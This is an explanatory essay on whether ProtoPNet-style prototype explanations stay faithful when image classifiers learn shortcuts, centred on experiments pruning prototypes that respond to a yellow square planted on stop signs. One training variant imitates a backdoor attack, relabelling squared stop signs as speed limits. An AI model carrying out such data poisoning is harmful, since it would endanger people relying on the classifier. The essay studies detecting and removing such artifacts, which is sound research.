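# Whether prototype-based explanations can be faithful when the network has learned shortcuts

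## How prototype networks explain themselves, and what faithfulness requires

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with examples stored from its training data. Given a photograph of a bird, it might match one region with the head of a particular clay-coloured sparrow and another with the wing of a second sparrow, score each match, and add the scores into a total for the species. The same comparisons serve as the explanation: this part of the picture looks like that part of a known example. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), published at NeurIPS in 2019, introduced the standard design, ProtoPNet. Many variants have followed. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) found 1,395 papers from 2019 to 2025 that cite the ProtoPNet paper, and 53 in leading venues that present or examine such networks.

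Image classifiers often learn shortcuts. For example, a network may label X-rays correctly by relying on a mark that one hospital leaves on its scans, then fail on scans from elsewhere. If the network displays its reasons, it should show that it relies on the mark, and a person who sees this should be able to remove that reliance. But an explanation may truthfully show the reliance even when it is very hard to remove.

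### From picture to score

ProtoPNet begins with a backbone, a standard convolutional neural network such as VGG, ResNet or DenseNet, already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. Chen and colleagues add two small layers to it. The backbone turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and each cell holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. People in the field call both the cell and the corresponding square of pixels a "patch", which is convenient but causes trouble later.

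A prototype is a vector of the same length. Each class has a fixed number of them, ten in the bird experiments, so a network for 200 species holds 2,000. For every prototype the network computes the squared distance d² to each of the 49 cell vectors and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero; *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) gives it as 10⁻⁴. With that value and natural logarithms, a perfect match scores 9.21. Once the squared distance d² is below about 0.1, each further tenfold fall adds roughly 2.3 points until the score nears that maximum. At large distances the similarity approaches zero. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities as the prototype's activation, which measures how strongly the prototype's pattern is present somewhere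 in the picture. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 for a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. By the formula, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.3.

The last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the activations. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

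An invented network with two classes, cow and camel, and two prototypes for each shows the whole calculation. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. The table lists the distance from each prototype to its best-matching cell.

| Prototype (class) | d², cow on a meadow | Activation | d², cow on a beach | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow's head (cow) | 0.02 | 3.93 | 0.02 | 3.93 |
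| Grass (cow) | 0.001 | 6.81 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| Camel's hump (camel) | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Sand (camel) | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 6.81 |
| **Cow score** | | 10.74 | | 4.62 |
| **Camel score** | | 1.79 | | 7.91 |

For the head prototype on the meadow, log(1.02 / 0.0201) is 3.93. Adding the grass score gives the cow class 10.74 points against 1.79, or a probability above 99.9 per cent. On the beach the head matches equally well, but the network predicts "camel" with a probability of 96 per cent. This is partly because the logarithm makes one very close match worth several moderate ones, and grass and sand match more closely than heads do.

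### Shortcuts, and why training does not prevent them

The cow is a textbook case of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as those of the real world. People usually use "a shortcut" to mean the feature behind such a rule, here the grass, which predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is meant to work. Exposing the shortcut requires pictures that break the coincidence between feature and label, which an ordinary test set lacks because it comes from the same source as the training data. When the shortcut is a concrete object in the images, such as a sticker, a watermark or a coloured patch, it is commonly called an artifact. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that could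 identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonably good predictions without learning much about the disease.

Nothing in ProtoPNet's training discourages it from using such features, and parts of the training may even favour them. Training has three stages, which can be repeated. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together while the last layer stays frozen, with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own class and −0.5 to every other class. This stage minimises the usual classification error plus a cluster cost and a separation cost. The cluster cost is the average, over the training images, of the smallest squared distance between any patch of the image and any prototype of its class. Lowering it encourages each image to have at least one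 patch close to one of its class's prototypes. The separation cost is the negative of the same average computed with the prototypes of all the other classes, so lowering it increases those distances. The −0.5 weights also discourage patches from resembling other classes' prototypes, since such a resemblance lowers the score of the image's own class.

Chen and colleagues explain that this pressure encourages each prototype to capture something characteristic of its class and absent from the others. A sticker placed on every picture of one class, and on no other, fits that description perfectly. It probably fits better than a beak, whose appearance, unlike the sticker's, changes with pose and light. Neither loss term depends on whether the captured feature is part of the object pictured.

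The next step, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training image of the same class. The prototype is then identical to a vector from a known image, so that image can stand for it in an explanation. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only a little, no class score changes by more than a fixed bound, and predictions with a large enough lead do not change. The guarantee is rather loose. With ten prototypes per class, the bound is a little under 7 points at best, so a prediction needs a lead of almost 14 before the theorem covers it. The theorem also covers only accuracy, not what the projected patch depicts.

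In the final stage of training, the algorithm keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed and fits only the last layer, with a penalty that pushes the weights between each prototype and the classes it doesn't belong to towards zero. The penalty is meant to remove explanations such as "this is a cow because it does not look like a camel". The optimisation problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Researchers who delete a prototype often refit the last layer in the same way, and the refitted layer can give new weight to whatever the remaining prototypes still encode.

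The loss in accuracy from using prototypes is modest. On cropped bird photographs, a ProtoPNet came within 3.5 percentage points of the same backbone without prototypes, and with two of the six backbones it did slightly better. Two of ProtoPNet's successors follow the same sequence of grid, similarity map, maximum and weighted sum, according to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025). One of them, PIP-Net, takes its similarity maps directly from the backbone's grid and stores no prototype vectors.

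### How the heatmap comes about

People can't interpret a vector of 128 numbers, so the network's matches have to be turned back into pictures. Before the network takes the maximum, each prototype has a 7 by 7 map with one similarity score per cell. The standard method enlarges this map to the 224 by 224 pixels of the original photograph, interpolating between cells, and overlays it as a heatmap. The warm area marks the part of the photograph that supposedly looks like the prototype.

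Chen and colleagues make the picture of the prototype by applying the same procedure to the training image that supplied its vector. They draw the smallest rectangle around all pixels whose enlarged similarity is in the top five per cent. In a picture of this size, that is about 2,500 pixels, enough to fill a 50-by-50 square if they lie together. An error in the enlargement therefore affects both halves of "this looks like that", the new picture and the stored example.

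### Three kinds of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful when it matches what drives the model's decision. For a prototype network, "faithful" can refer to at least three different claims, and much of the disagreement in the literature seems to come from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

*Faithfulness of score* is the claim that the class score is the weighted sum shown to the user. ProtoPNet satisfies it, because the activations and weights shown are the numbers the network multiplied and added, and anyone can redo the sum. An explanation that lists only the top few of 2,000 prototypes is incomplete, but the ten prototypes of a class account for nearly all of its score because the weights connecting prototypes to other classes end up near zero. Elhadri and colleagues give three reasons why researchers regard ProtoPNet as inherently interpretable, and two of them concern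 the score: the decision layer is a simple linear model, and the decision rests solely on the prototypes.

Computing class scores as exact weighted sums does not by itself make a network interpretable. An ordinary ResNet also ends in a linear layer, so its class scores are exact weighted sums like ProtoPNet's, but no one knows what the quantities in the sum represent. ProtoPNet adds a picture for each quantity, but its architecture does not guarantee that the picture accurately shows what the quantity represents.

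*Faithfulness of location* is the claim that the highlighted pixels caused the activation. The heatmap correctly shows which cell of the grid matched best, but its placement on the image is right only if that cell's vector came from the 32 by 32 square of pixels directly beneath it. Each convolution and pooling step in the backbone mixes a position with its neighbours, and after dozens of steps one cell can depend on a large part of the picture. Gautam and colleagues identify this as a basic flaw of the method, because the enlargement doesn't account for how the backbone works and relevance can end up in the wrong place. A token in the corner of an X-ray could alter the vector of a cell in the middle of the lung. The heatmap would then highlight the lung, and a doctor would read it as a medical reason.

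*Faithfulness of meaning* is the claim that a prototype responds to what a person takes it to stand for. Suppose the heatmap identifies the right pixels, and they show the head of a sparrow. The network may be reacting to the colour of the crown, the texture of the feathers, the curve of the outline, or some combination with no name. As Elhadri and colleagues note, the match does not show which. Their third reason for regarding ProtoPNet as interpretable is that prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. This is a claim about faithfulness of meaning, and unlike the other two reasons, it does not follow from the design.

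In the original paper, Chen and colleagues reason that a high activation means some patch vector lies close to the prototype, and that the picture therefore contains a similar *concept*. The closeness follows from the arithmetic, but the step from closeness to concept is an empirical claim about the backbone, which the paper supports with examples. The patches nearest to one prototype are all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those nearest to another are all yellow wing stripes. Chen and colleagues report that this is generally true of their prototypes, and it may well be, on birds. Such examples show that the patches nearest to a prototype look alike to people, but they leave open whether the network groups them for the reason people see. This question is most pressing when a sticker or a patch of grass appears with the head every time.

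### A truthful explanation is not a repair

In the example of the cow on the beach, the explanation for "camel" is entirely faithful if the prototypes represent what their pictures suggest, because 6.81 of the 7.91 points came from sand. But a faithful explanation doesn't improve the network, which will keep classifying cows on beaches as camels, with explanations that correctly identify sand as the reason.

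Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write in one of the general principles in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that an interpretable model does not necessarily create trust and may just as well create distrust. It permits "a decision of trust, rather than trust itself". On that view, an explanation that exposes a shortcut has fully succeeded, even if the only sensible response is to withdraw the model.

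The form of the network does not prevent shortcuts either. *IAIA-BL* (2021) presents a prototype-based model for mammograms and describes the danger as confounding, where a model uses incorrect information or reasoning even when its decision is correct. A shorter companion paper, *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), reports that a plain ProtoPNet and an ordinary VGG-16 both used regions entirely outside the one containing the lesion. According to the paper, nothing restricted them from using confounding information, "and thus [they] do so freely". This finding should be read with some care because it depends on activation maps, and ProtoPNet's maps can be unreliable about location, as described above. Still, it would be odd if the two networks had behaved differently, since both get their features from the same kind of backbone.

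The two questions therefore need different measurements. One can check whether an explanation is truthful by covering the highlighted pixels or removing the prototype and seeing whether the score changes as the explanation implies. To check whether the network has stopped using an artifact, one compares its accuracy on two versions of the same test. In the clean test, no image of the affected class contains the artifact, and in the artifact test, every image of that class does. A network that does well on the artifact test and poorly on the clean test relies on the artifact, whatever its heatmaps show, while a repaired network should do well on both.

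Success on one question can even hide failure on the other. A training method that penalises heatmaps for falling on a sticker may produce heatmaps that avoid it, while information about the sticker still enters through neighbouring cells. Conversely, a network could stop depending on the sticker entirely and still produce heatmaps that highlight misleading places.

### The case for interpretable design, and the hope of removal

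The people who developed these networks had reason to expect them to solve both problems at once. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a co-author of the ProtoPNet paper, made the general case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objects to the common practice of training an opaque model and then building a second, "post-hoc" method to explain it. She argues that such an explanation cannot agree completely with the original model, because if it did, it would be the model and the original would be unnecessary. If explanations are right 90 per cent of the time, the user cannot tell whether a given one is among the 10 per cent that are wrong. She also objects that heatmaps for ordinary networks show which parts of an image a network focuses on, but not what it does with them. In one of her illustrations, two heatmaps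 of the same photograph of a dog look essentially the same, though one is offered as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute".

For important decisions, she recommends models built to make their reasoning visible. Her example for images is the prototype network, whose explanations she describes as "the actual computations of the model". Chen and colleagues similarly say that the explanations take part in the classification, whereas post-hoc methods are fitted to a finished network. Both descriptions are correct for the score but apply less well to the pictures, because the standard heatmap is produced by an enlargement step that plays no part in the classification.

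Rudin also ties the argument to shortcuts, expecting that what a network has learned will be visible. She recalls a network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which refers to the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's lungs. She writes that the issue "would never have gone unnoticed" if the researchers had used an interpretable model, or even an explained one. The claim comes from a commentary, with no experiment to test it, and the researchers did notice the problem.

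Four years later, Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) still started from this in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*. They observe that confounds such as text in lung scans, or patches of sky and foliage behind birds, end up as prototypes, and they argue that a confound can influence the output only if the prototypes recognise it. Gautam and colleagues state the full hope in order to test it. The hope is that if the model has learned an artifact, at least one prototype of the affected class must reflect it, and that a person can rid the model of the artifact by identifying and pruning all such prototypes, which means deleting them or setting their last-layer weights to zero.

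Early results gave this some plausibility. Chen and colleagues found that some prototypes landed on background, and that an automatic rule could prune them because their nearest training patches came from a mixture of classes. But the rule works only on background that is uninformative about class. A hospital's token is a useful shortcut because it appears mostly in one class, so nearly all the nearest patches of a prototype for it would come from that class. The rule would keep that prototype, so a person has to check the prototypes for artifacts.

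Rudin's own group was more cautious about removing shortcut prototypes than about detecting them. In a 2021 list of open problems, Rudin and colleagues describe a mammogram model with a prototype of "text", such as a doctor's notes or a patient's ID left on some training images. One way to fix the model is to remove such prototypes, but that can leave some classes with fewer prototypes than others and bias the result. They left open how to replace the prototypes with better ones without harming performance or retraining from scratch. They seem to take for granted that deleting the prototype would stop the text from affecting the decision.

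All influence on the class score passes through the prototypes, so faithfulness of score implies that if the network uses an artifact, the activation of at least one prototype must change when the artifact appears. A person can find that prototype only if its picture shows the artifact, which also requires faithfulness of location and of meaning. Pruning works only if the remaining prototypes respond little or not at all to the artifact, and none of the three kinds of faithfulness guarantees this. The argument for pruning assumes, without support, that only the prototypes that look like the artifact respond to it.

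In the invented network, deleting the grass and sand prototypes corrects the error, and the cow on the beach scores 3.93 for cow against 1.10 for camel. But that calculation assumed that the cell over the cow's head contains a head and nothing else. Suppose instead that its vector has absorbed some of the surrounding meadow, so that on a beach the squared distance to the head prototype is 0.6 instead of 0.02. The activation then falls to 0.98, below the 1.10 for the camel's hump, and the network again classifies the cow as a camel, even though no grass or sand prototype remains. This condition, in which information about one feature is spread over many prototypes and mixed with information about others, is usually called entanglement. Only experiments can establish how much of it a trained network contains. When Gautam and colleagues put a yellow square on stop signs and pruned the prototypes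 that seemed to show it, the square still had an influence. Later work that switched off prototypes in PIP-Net on medical images had partial success.

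## Traffic signs with an added sticker: pruning the artifact prototypes fails

In an August 2021 preprint, Gautam and colleagues directly tested whether pruning artifact prototypes stops a network from relying on the artifact. *Pattern Recognition* published a revised version in 2023. They added the artifact to the pictures themselves, so they knew which ones contained it and could measure how much the network depended on it.

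The pictures come from the LISA traffic sign dataset, a collection of video frames from a moving car. The dataset's 47 kinds of sign are merged into five classes: restrictions, speed limits, stop signs, warnings and yield signs. The artifact is a yellow square, resembling a post-it note, at the bottom of the stop sign. In three versions of the training data, the square appears on 100, 50 or 20 per cent of the stop signs, and all the labels are correct. In a fourth version, it appears on 15 per cent of the stop signs, and those signs are labelled "speed limit". This imitates a backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with the training data so that a chosen mark triggers a chosen wrong answer. The preprint gives the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign because someone has stuck a note on it.

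Gautam and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet for each version, with a ResNet34 backbone and ten prototypes per class (50 in all), using the settings from the original ProtoPNet paper. Every ten epochs (passes through the training data), they projected the prototypes onto training patches and then trained the last layer for 20 epochs. The table shows the percentage of stop signs each network classified correctly on the artifact test, where every stop sign has the square, and on the clean test, where none does. Random guessing among the five classes would score 20%.

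| Training data | Test | Trained network | After removing prototypes | After refitting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on 100% of stop signs | Artifact | 100 | 21.6 | 88.8 |
| | Clean | 6.5 | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| Square on 50% of stop signs | Artifact | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Clean | 94.6 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| Square on 20% of stop signs | Artifact | 99.7 | not reported | not reported |
| | Clean | 95.8 | not reported | not reported |
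| Square on 15%, relabelled "speed limit" | Artifact | 1.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| | Clean | 96.0 | 96.0 | 95.6 |

The journal version reports the same accuracies as the preprint, except for the first clean test, where the preprint gives 6.3 per cent in its text and 6.5 in its table. The journal version gives 6.5 in both places.

### When every stop sign has the square

The first network relied on the square almost completely. It recognised every stop sign that had one but only 6.5 per cent of those without, which is well below chance. Every stop sign in its training data had a square, so the network could classify them correctly without learning the octagon or the lettering.

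Gautam and colleagues next looked for the prototypes responsible. In the standard heatmaps, none of the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly centred on the square, though prototypes 6 and 8 seemed to cover part of it. To check this without relying on the heatmaps, they deleted each stop-sign prototype on its own, then each pair, and ran the artifact test after each deletion. Accuracy fell only when they deleted prototype 6 or 8, and it fell furthest, by 78.39 percentage points, when they deleted both. The heatmaps and the removal test therefore both pointed to prototypes 6 and 8 as the ones to prune.

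Deleting the two prototypes left an accuracy of 21.6 per cent on the artifact test and 38.2 per cent on the clean test. The network now misses most stop signs with or without a square, so it is unusable. At this stage, pruning does seem to have removed the shortcut, because the square no longer helps and even hurts slightly. The obvious remedy for the low accuracy is to refit the last layer so that the network classifies signs using the remaining prototypes.

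Refitting raised accuracy on the artifact test to 88.8 per cent, while accuracy on the clean test stayed at 38.2 per cent. The two tests differ only in the square, so the network must have classified at least 50.6 per cent of the stop signs correctly with it and wrongly without it. That conclusion doesn't depend on any heatmap. The activations of the 48 remaining prototypes still contained information about the square, and the new weights used it, so deleting the prototypes that seemed to show the artifact did not end its influence on this network.

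It is hard to explain why deleting prototypes 6 and 8 raised accuracy on the clean test from 6.5 to 38.2 per cent before any refitting. Activations are never negative, and ProtoPNet's last layer has no constant term, so deleting a stop-sign prototype with a positive weight for its own class lowers the stop-sign score on every image. Accuracy on stop signs can rise only if a deleted prototype counted more for some other class than for its own. That would be unusual, because standard training pushes the weights to other classes towards zero. Gautam and colleagues don't explain the rise. It is also odd that refitting changed one accuracy by 67 points and left the other unchanged to the first decimal. The main result holds either way, because it depends on the gap between the two tests after refitting.

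### When only some stop signs have it

The network relies much less on the square when the training data include stop signs without one. To recognise those, it has to learn something about the signs themselves. The gap between the artifact test and the clean test is 93.5 points when every stop sign in training has a square, 5.4 points when half do and 3.9 points when a fifth do.

Gautam and colleagues repeated the pruning on the network from the 50 per cent data, this time removing prototypes 4 and 9, as the heatmaps suggested. Accuracy on the artifact test stayed at 100 per cent, both before and after refitting. They count this as further evidence that the heatmaps are misleading, but it is weak evidence because a perfectly repaired network would also recognise every stop sign with a square on it. A repair would raise accuracy on the clean test, which instead fell from 94.6 to 93.0 per cent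 after pruning and returned to 94.5 after refitting. So pruning did not help, but there was little to correct. The paper gives single figures, without repeated runs or error ranges, and a difference of a point or so could easily be chance. It reports no pruning for the 20 per cent data.

The relabelled data make a better test, because the network has learned what a stop sign looks like and the square overrides that knowledge. A low score on the artifact test here means the backdoor works. The trained network recognised 96 per cent of ordinary stop signs but only 1 per cent of those with a square. It classified most of the signs with a square as speed limits. According to the heatmaps, only prototype 4 of the speed-limit class had picked up the square, and the other nine depicted speed-limit signs. Removing prototype 4 should therefore have restored recognition of the stop signs with a square,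 but it raised accuracy on them only from 1.0 to 6.5 per cent, and refitting the last layer lowered it to 2.5 per cent.

Pruning failed in this network even before the last layer was refitted, so refitting didn't cause the failure. With prototype 4 removed, the square still caused errors on more than nine out of ten stop signs. Some of that effect may come from the other speed-limit prototypes, as Gautam and colleagues conclude. But the training objective suggests that the square may also act through the stop-sign prototypes. When a stop sign has a square and the label "speed limit", the separation cost pushes the patches that show its lettering away from the stop-sign prototypes, while the same lettering on an ordinary stop sign should stay close to them. The backbone can do both only if the square alters the vectors of cells elsewhere on the sign. If it learned to do this, the square would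 suppress the stop-sign activations, and pruning speed-limit prototypes would not restore them. Measuring those activations with and without the square would show how much this suppression matters.

### What the finer maps showed

To find out why pruning failed, Gautam and colleagues developed Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), a method that produces more precise heatmaps by tracing a prototype's activation back through the backbone's layers to individual pixels. They applied it to the network trained on the 50 per cent data. On a stop sign with a square, the standard heatmaps highlighted broad areas near the square, whereas the PRP maps highlighted the square itself for all ten stop-sign prototypes. The response was stronger in prototypes 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10 than in 1, 6 and 8. The standard heatmaps had therefore correctly shown that prototypes 4 and 9 responded to the square,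 but had not shown this for at least five others that responded strongly. In the relabelled case, the PRP maps also indicated that almost all the speed-limit prototypes responded to the square.

On this evidence, Gautam and colleagues conclude that information about the artifact is entangled throughout the network, so pruning cannot work. They propose instead to cluster the training images' PRP maps to find the images that contain the artifact, then retrain without those images. This remedy needs some clean examples of the affected class, because if every stop sign had a square, removing the contaminated images would remove the whole class.

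The claim that all ten prototypes respond to the square needs qualification. Prototypes 6 and 8 of this network reacted strongly even to random noise, and Gautam and colleagues say that these two had learned nothing specific. (They are unrelated to prototypes 6 and 8 of the first network, which was trained separately.) The researchers sorted the other eight by eye into groups for the square, the lettering and the corners of the sign. A prototype that mainly responds to lettering may still react to a square just below the letters, and the PRP map of prototype 5 highlights both the square and the letters "ST". The word "entanglement" describes this mixture. But a map shows where an activation comes from in one picture, not how much the class score would change if the square were absent. To measure that, one would have to remove the square and record each activation again.

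The two main pieces of evidence also come from different networks. Pruning failed dramatically in the network trained on the 100 per cent data, but the maps showing ten prototypes that respond to the square come from the network trained on the 50 per cent data, where the square made little difference to accuracy. Gautam and colleagues use the second network to explain the failure in the first. The explanation is plausible, since a network that saw the square on every stop sign is unlikely to have fewer prototypes that respond to it, but it remains an inference. The maps and a clear failure of pruning come from the same network only in the relabelled case.

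The results were somewhat different for an artifact that nobody planted. In PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs, between 15 and 20 per cent of the horse pictures have a photographer's watermark. Gautam and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on this collection and sorted the PRP maps of the horse prototypes in the same way. They found groups for the horse's face, its legs, the presence of a rider, the watermark and the background. Some prototypes therefore seem to have represented the watermark and little else. Pruning should work best in such a case, but Gautam and colleagues do not report trying it.

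There is some independent support for trusting the PRP maps. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) compared several ways of drawing prototypes and found PRP more faithful than the standard enlargement. On photographs of birds, the enlargement made prototypes appear to rest on the background when most of them rested on the bird. Coarse heatmaps can evidently create a false impression of bias, as they did with the birds, or conceal a real reliance on an artifact, as they did with the stop signs.

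### Entangled prototypes or spare copies

Gautam and colleagues give two reasons why pruning fails. The first is that the standard heatmaps are too coarse to show which prototypes respond to the artifact. If that were the only problem, a person with better maps could prune the right prototypes and repair the network. The second is that nearly every prototype responds to the artifact. In that case, perfect maps would make the explanation faithful but would not repair the network, because pruning every prototype that responds would remove the whole class.

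The results from the 100 per cent data fit the second reason, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that the network had redundant prototypes. Suppose four of the ten prototypes detected the yellow square and little else, and 6 and 8 were just the two with the highest activations. Deleting those two would sharply lower the stop-sign score, and refitting would restore it by giving more weight to the other two. The table would look much the same, but nothing would be entangled, and deleting all four would remove the square's influence.

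ProtoPNet's training allows several prototypes to copy the same feature. The cluster cost requires only one nearby prototype per image, and no term in Chen and colleagues' objective keeps prototypes of the same class apart. Several prototypes could easily converge on a feature as regular as the yellow square.

The removal test cannot rule this out, because it covered only single prototypes and pairs. If prototypes 6 and 8 together give the stop-sign class enough points to win, deleting any of the others makes no difference to accuracy, however strongly those others respond to the square. Their contribution shows only after 6 and 8 are removed. Gautam and colleagues stopped after one round. A better test would continue, each time deleting the next most responsive prototype, refitting, and measuring the gap between the artifact test and the clean test. If the cause was spare copies, they would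 run out after a few rounds and the gap would close, whereas with real entanglement the gap would persist until hardly any stop-sign prototypes were left.

There is still a reason to expect some entanglement in the 100 per cent case. After projection, all ten stop-sign prototypes are vectors from pictures with a square in them. Cells mix in information from their surroundings, so even a prototype from the top of the sign may contain a trace of the square at the bottom. The size of these traces is unknown, and they could well be small compared with the contribution of a prototype taken from the square itself.

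### The data behind the refit

The 88.8 per cent result also depends on which images Gautam and colleagues used to refit the last layer, which they do not specify. They probably used the training images, as is standard, since Gautam describes the code in the paper's repository, *PRP*, as built on the official ProtoPNet implementation. The repository's instructions don't confirm this, because they cover only how to make PRP maps.

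If the refit used the original training images, every stop sign in it had a square. Any weights that picked up the square again lowered the error, and there were no images on which using the square raised it. Such a refit is a good test of whether the remaining prototypes still contain information about the square, but a poor test of whether the network could manage without that information, because it never has to on these images.

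Because accuracy on the clean test stayed at 38.2 per cent, Gautam and colleagues also argue that refitting did not lead the model to use meaningful features of stop signs. That is true of the refitted model, but it is little evidence of what the eight remaining stop-sign prototypes could support. They may also respond to the octagon or the lettering, and refitting on data where the square is always present would have done little to make the last layer use those responses. Refitting on stop signs without squares, or on a mixture, would have shown whether they do. If accuracy on the clean test had then improved, it would have meant that the backbone had learned something about the signs that the last layer was ignoring.

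This distinction is of little help to someone who has only contaminated data. A hospital whose scans of sick patients all have the same marking has no clean examples to refit on, and the experiment reproduced that situation. Where clean examples exist, the 100 per cent case understates what refitting can do. This objection applies less to the relabelled case, because its training data contained plenty of ordinary stop signs and pruning had already failed before the refit.

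### How far the result extends

All the pruning experiments used one collection of traffic signs, one backbone and one artifact of uniform colour and shape. In the journal version, Gautam and colleagues call for testing PRP on more datasets and other artifacts, and the clustering on classes with several artifacts at once. The backbone may also matter, because a network that spreads its features differently might respond differently to pruning. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* found that a ProtoPNet with a VGG19 backbone had markedly more prototypes located off the bird than one with ResNet50, even when the maps were made with PRP.

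Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the traffic-sign test on a newer prototype network. In 2025, Schlinge and colleagues evaluated ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on pictures of birds, other animals and cars, and in one dataset they deliberately gave the training and test pictures different backgrounds. This is relevant to shortcuts in general, but they added no artifact whose influence they could track through pruning and refitting.

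The closest later experiment is in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), which added coloured patches to the training photographs of birds, trained a ProtoPNet on them and asked 31 people to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a patch. The paper mainly presents a different way of removing prototypes, but it also points out that the ordinary way, removing a prototype and then retraining the last layer, doesn't guarantee that the prototype stays removed. If removal only sets the prototype's weights to zero, retraining can raise them again. This could have happened with the stop signs, in which case the recovery to 88.8 per cent would not be evidence about the remaining prototypes. It probably didn't, because a last layer that could use prototypes 6 and 8 again should have returned to 100 per cent.

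Research on ordinary image classifiers indirectly supports the idea that a shortcut is hard to remove at one point in a network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) divides shortcut learning into two processes, encoding the misleading feature and forgetting the genuine one, and finds that neither happens in a single layer. Earlier layers typically contribute more to the encoding and later layers more to the forgetting. If the same holds for the backbone of a ProtoPNet, both processes are largely complete before the network compares anything with a prototype. Deleting prototypes would then leave the square in the grid's vectors, and it could not restore stop sign features that the backbone had stopped passing on.

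## Better explanations of the same network: relevance propagation, Shapley values and sufficiency proofs

Pruning tries to change what a network does. A more modest aim is to describe the unchanged network correctly, so that people can at least see the shortcut. ProtoPNet's class score is already an exact sum of its prototypes' contributions, so this approach only needs to improve the pictures, which should show the pixels that raised each prototype's activation.

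### Why enlarging the grid misplaces relevance

The standard heatmap stretches a 7 by 7 map of similarities over the photograph, which assumes that each cell describes the square of pixels beneath it. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) gives a tiny network for which this is false. Its input has 3 by 3 pixels, all zero except the one in the top left corner. It has two convolutional layers, each with a filter that gives every position the value of its upper-left neighbour. The first layer therefore moves the bright pixel to the centre. The second layer also shrinks the grid to 2 by 2, and the value lands in the bottom right cell. When this grid is enlarged, the heatmap highlights the bottom right of the picture, although the only pixel that mattered is in the top left.

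The example proves that the architecture guarantees nothing about location. It does not measure the error in a trained network, whose filters are unlikely to push everything in one direction. But the error can be large because, according to Wolf and colleagues, the whole picture can influence each cell after a few layers of the usual backbones.

Wolf and colleagues also check the heatmap against axioms that earlier researchers proposed for any method that assigns credit to pixels. The "dummy" axiom says a pixel with no effect should get no credit, and the heatmap violates this in the tiny network. "Completeness" requires the credits to add up to the change in the output. The heatmap fails this because it colours all 49 cells when only one produced the activation. "Sensitivity" requires some credit for every pixel that makes a difference, but keeping only the top five per cent discards many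 of those pixels.

Their remaining complaint, about "linearity", seems less serious. The class score is a linear function of the activations, which are the numbers the user sees. It is not linear in the distances, because ProtoPNet uses a logarithm to convert distances into activations.

### Prototypical Relevance Propagation, step by step

PRP, which produced the finer maps of the stop signs, replaces the enlargement with a calculation that runs backwards through the network. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older technique that divides an output among the units that produced it, layer by layer, back to the pixels. PRP starts from the activation of a single prototype instead of the usual class score, so each prototype gets its own map.

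The calculation begins by assigning the entire activation to the best-matching cell, since the network discarded the other 48 when it took the maximum.

Next, it divides that amount among the cell's 128 channels, which are the individual numbers in its vector. A channel gets more if its value is close to the prototype's value:

share of channel c = γ_c / (sum of all γ + ε), where γ_c = 1 / ((z_c − p_c)² + ε)

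Here z_c is the cell's value in channel c, p_c is the prototype's value, and ε is again a small constant. If ε is 10⁻⁴, a channel that matches exactly has a γ of 10,000, while one that is off by 0.1 has a γ of about 99.

The formula uses only the difference between the two values, so a channel near zero in both vectors gets as much relevance as one that is high in both. Gautam and colleagues do not discuss this consequence. On the training image that supplied the prototype, projection made the two vectors identical, so every difference is zero and each channel gets 1/128 of the activation. The map of a prototype's own source image therefore shows what contributed to that cell as a whole, without emphasizing the channels that make the prototype distinctive.

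Finally, PRP passes these amounts back through the convolutional layers to the pixels. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. If three inputs contributed +3, +1 and −2, they receive three quarters, one quarter and none of the relevance. At the first layer, a variant of the rule accounts for the range of possible pixel values. Gautam and colleagues report in the journal version that computing one map takes 0.71 seconds on average, compared with 0.001 seconds for the enlargement.

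### A test with pixels in order of relevance

To compare the two kinds of map, Gautam and colleagues started with an image of random pixels and gradually replaced them with the pixels of a real stop sign, beginning with those that a map ranked as most relevant. If the ranking is good, the prototype's activation should rise quickly. They tested 50 stop signs, each with and without the yellow square, on the network trained with the square on half of its stop signs, and averaged the results over the prototypes. With both sets of pictures, the activation rose considerably faster when the pixels were added in PRP's order than in the standard heatmap's order. They report the same for the class score. They present the results as curves, without a summary number.

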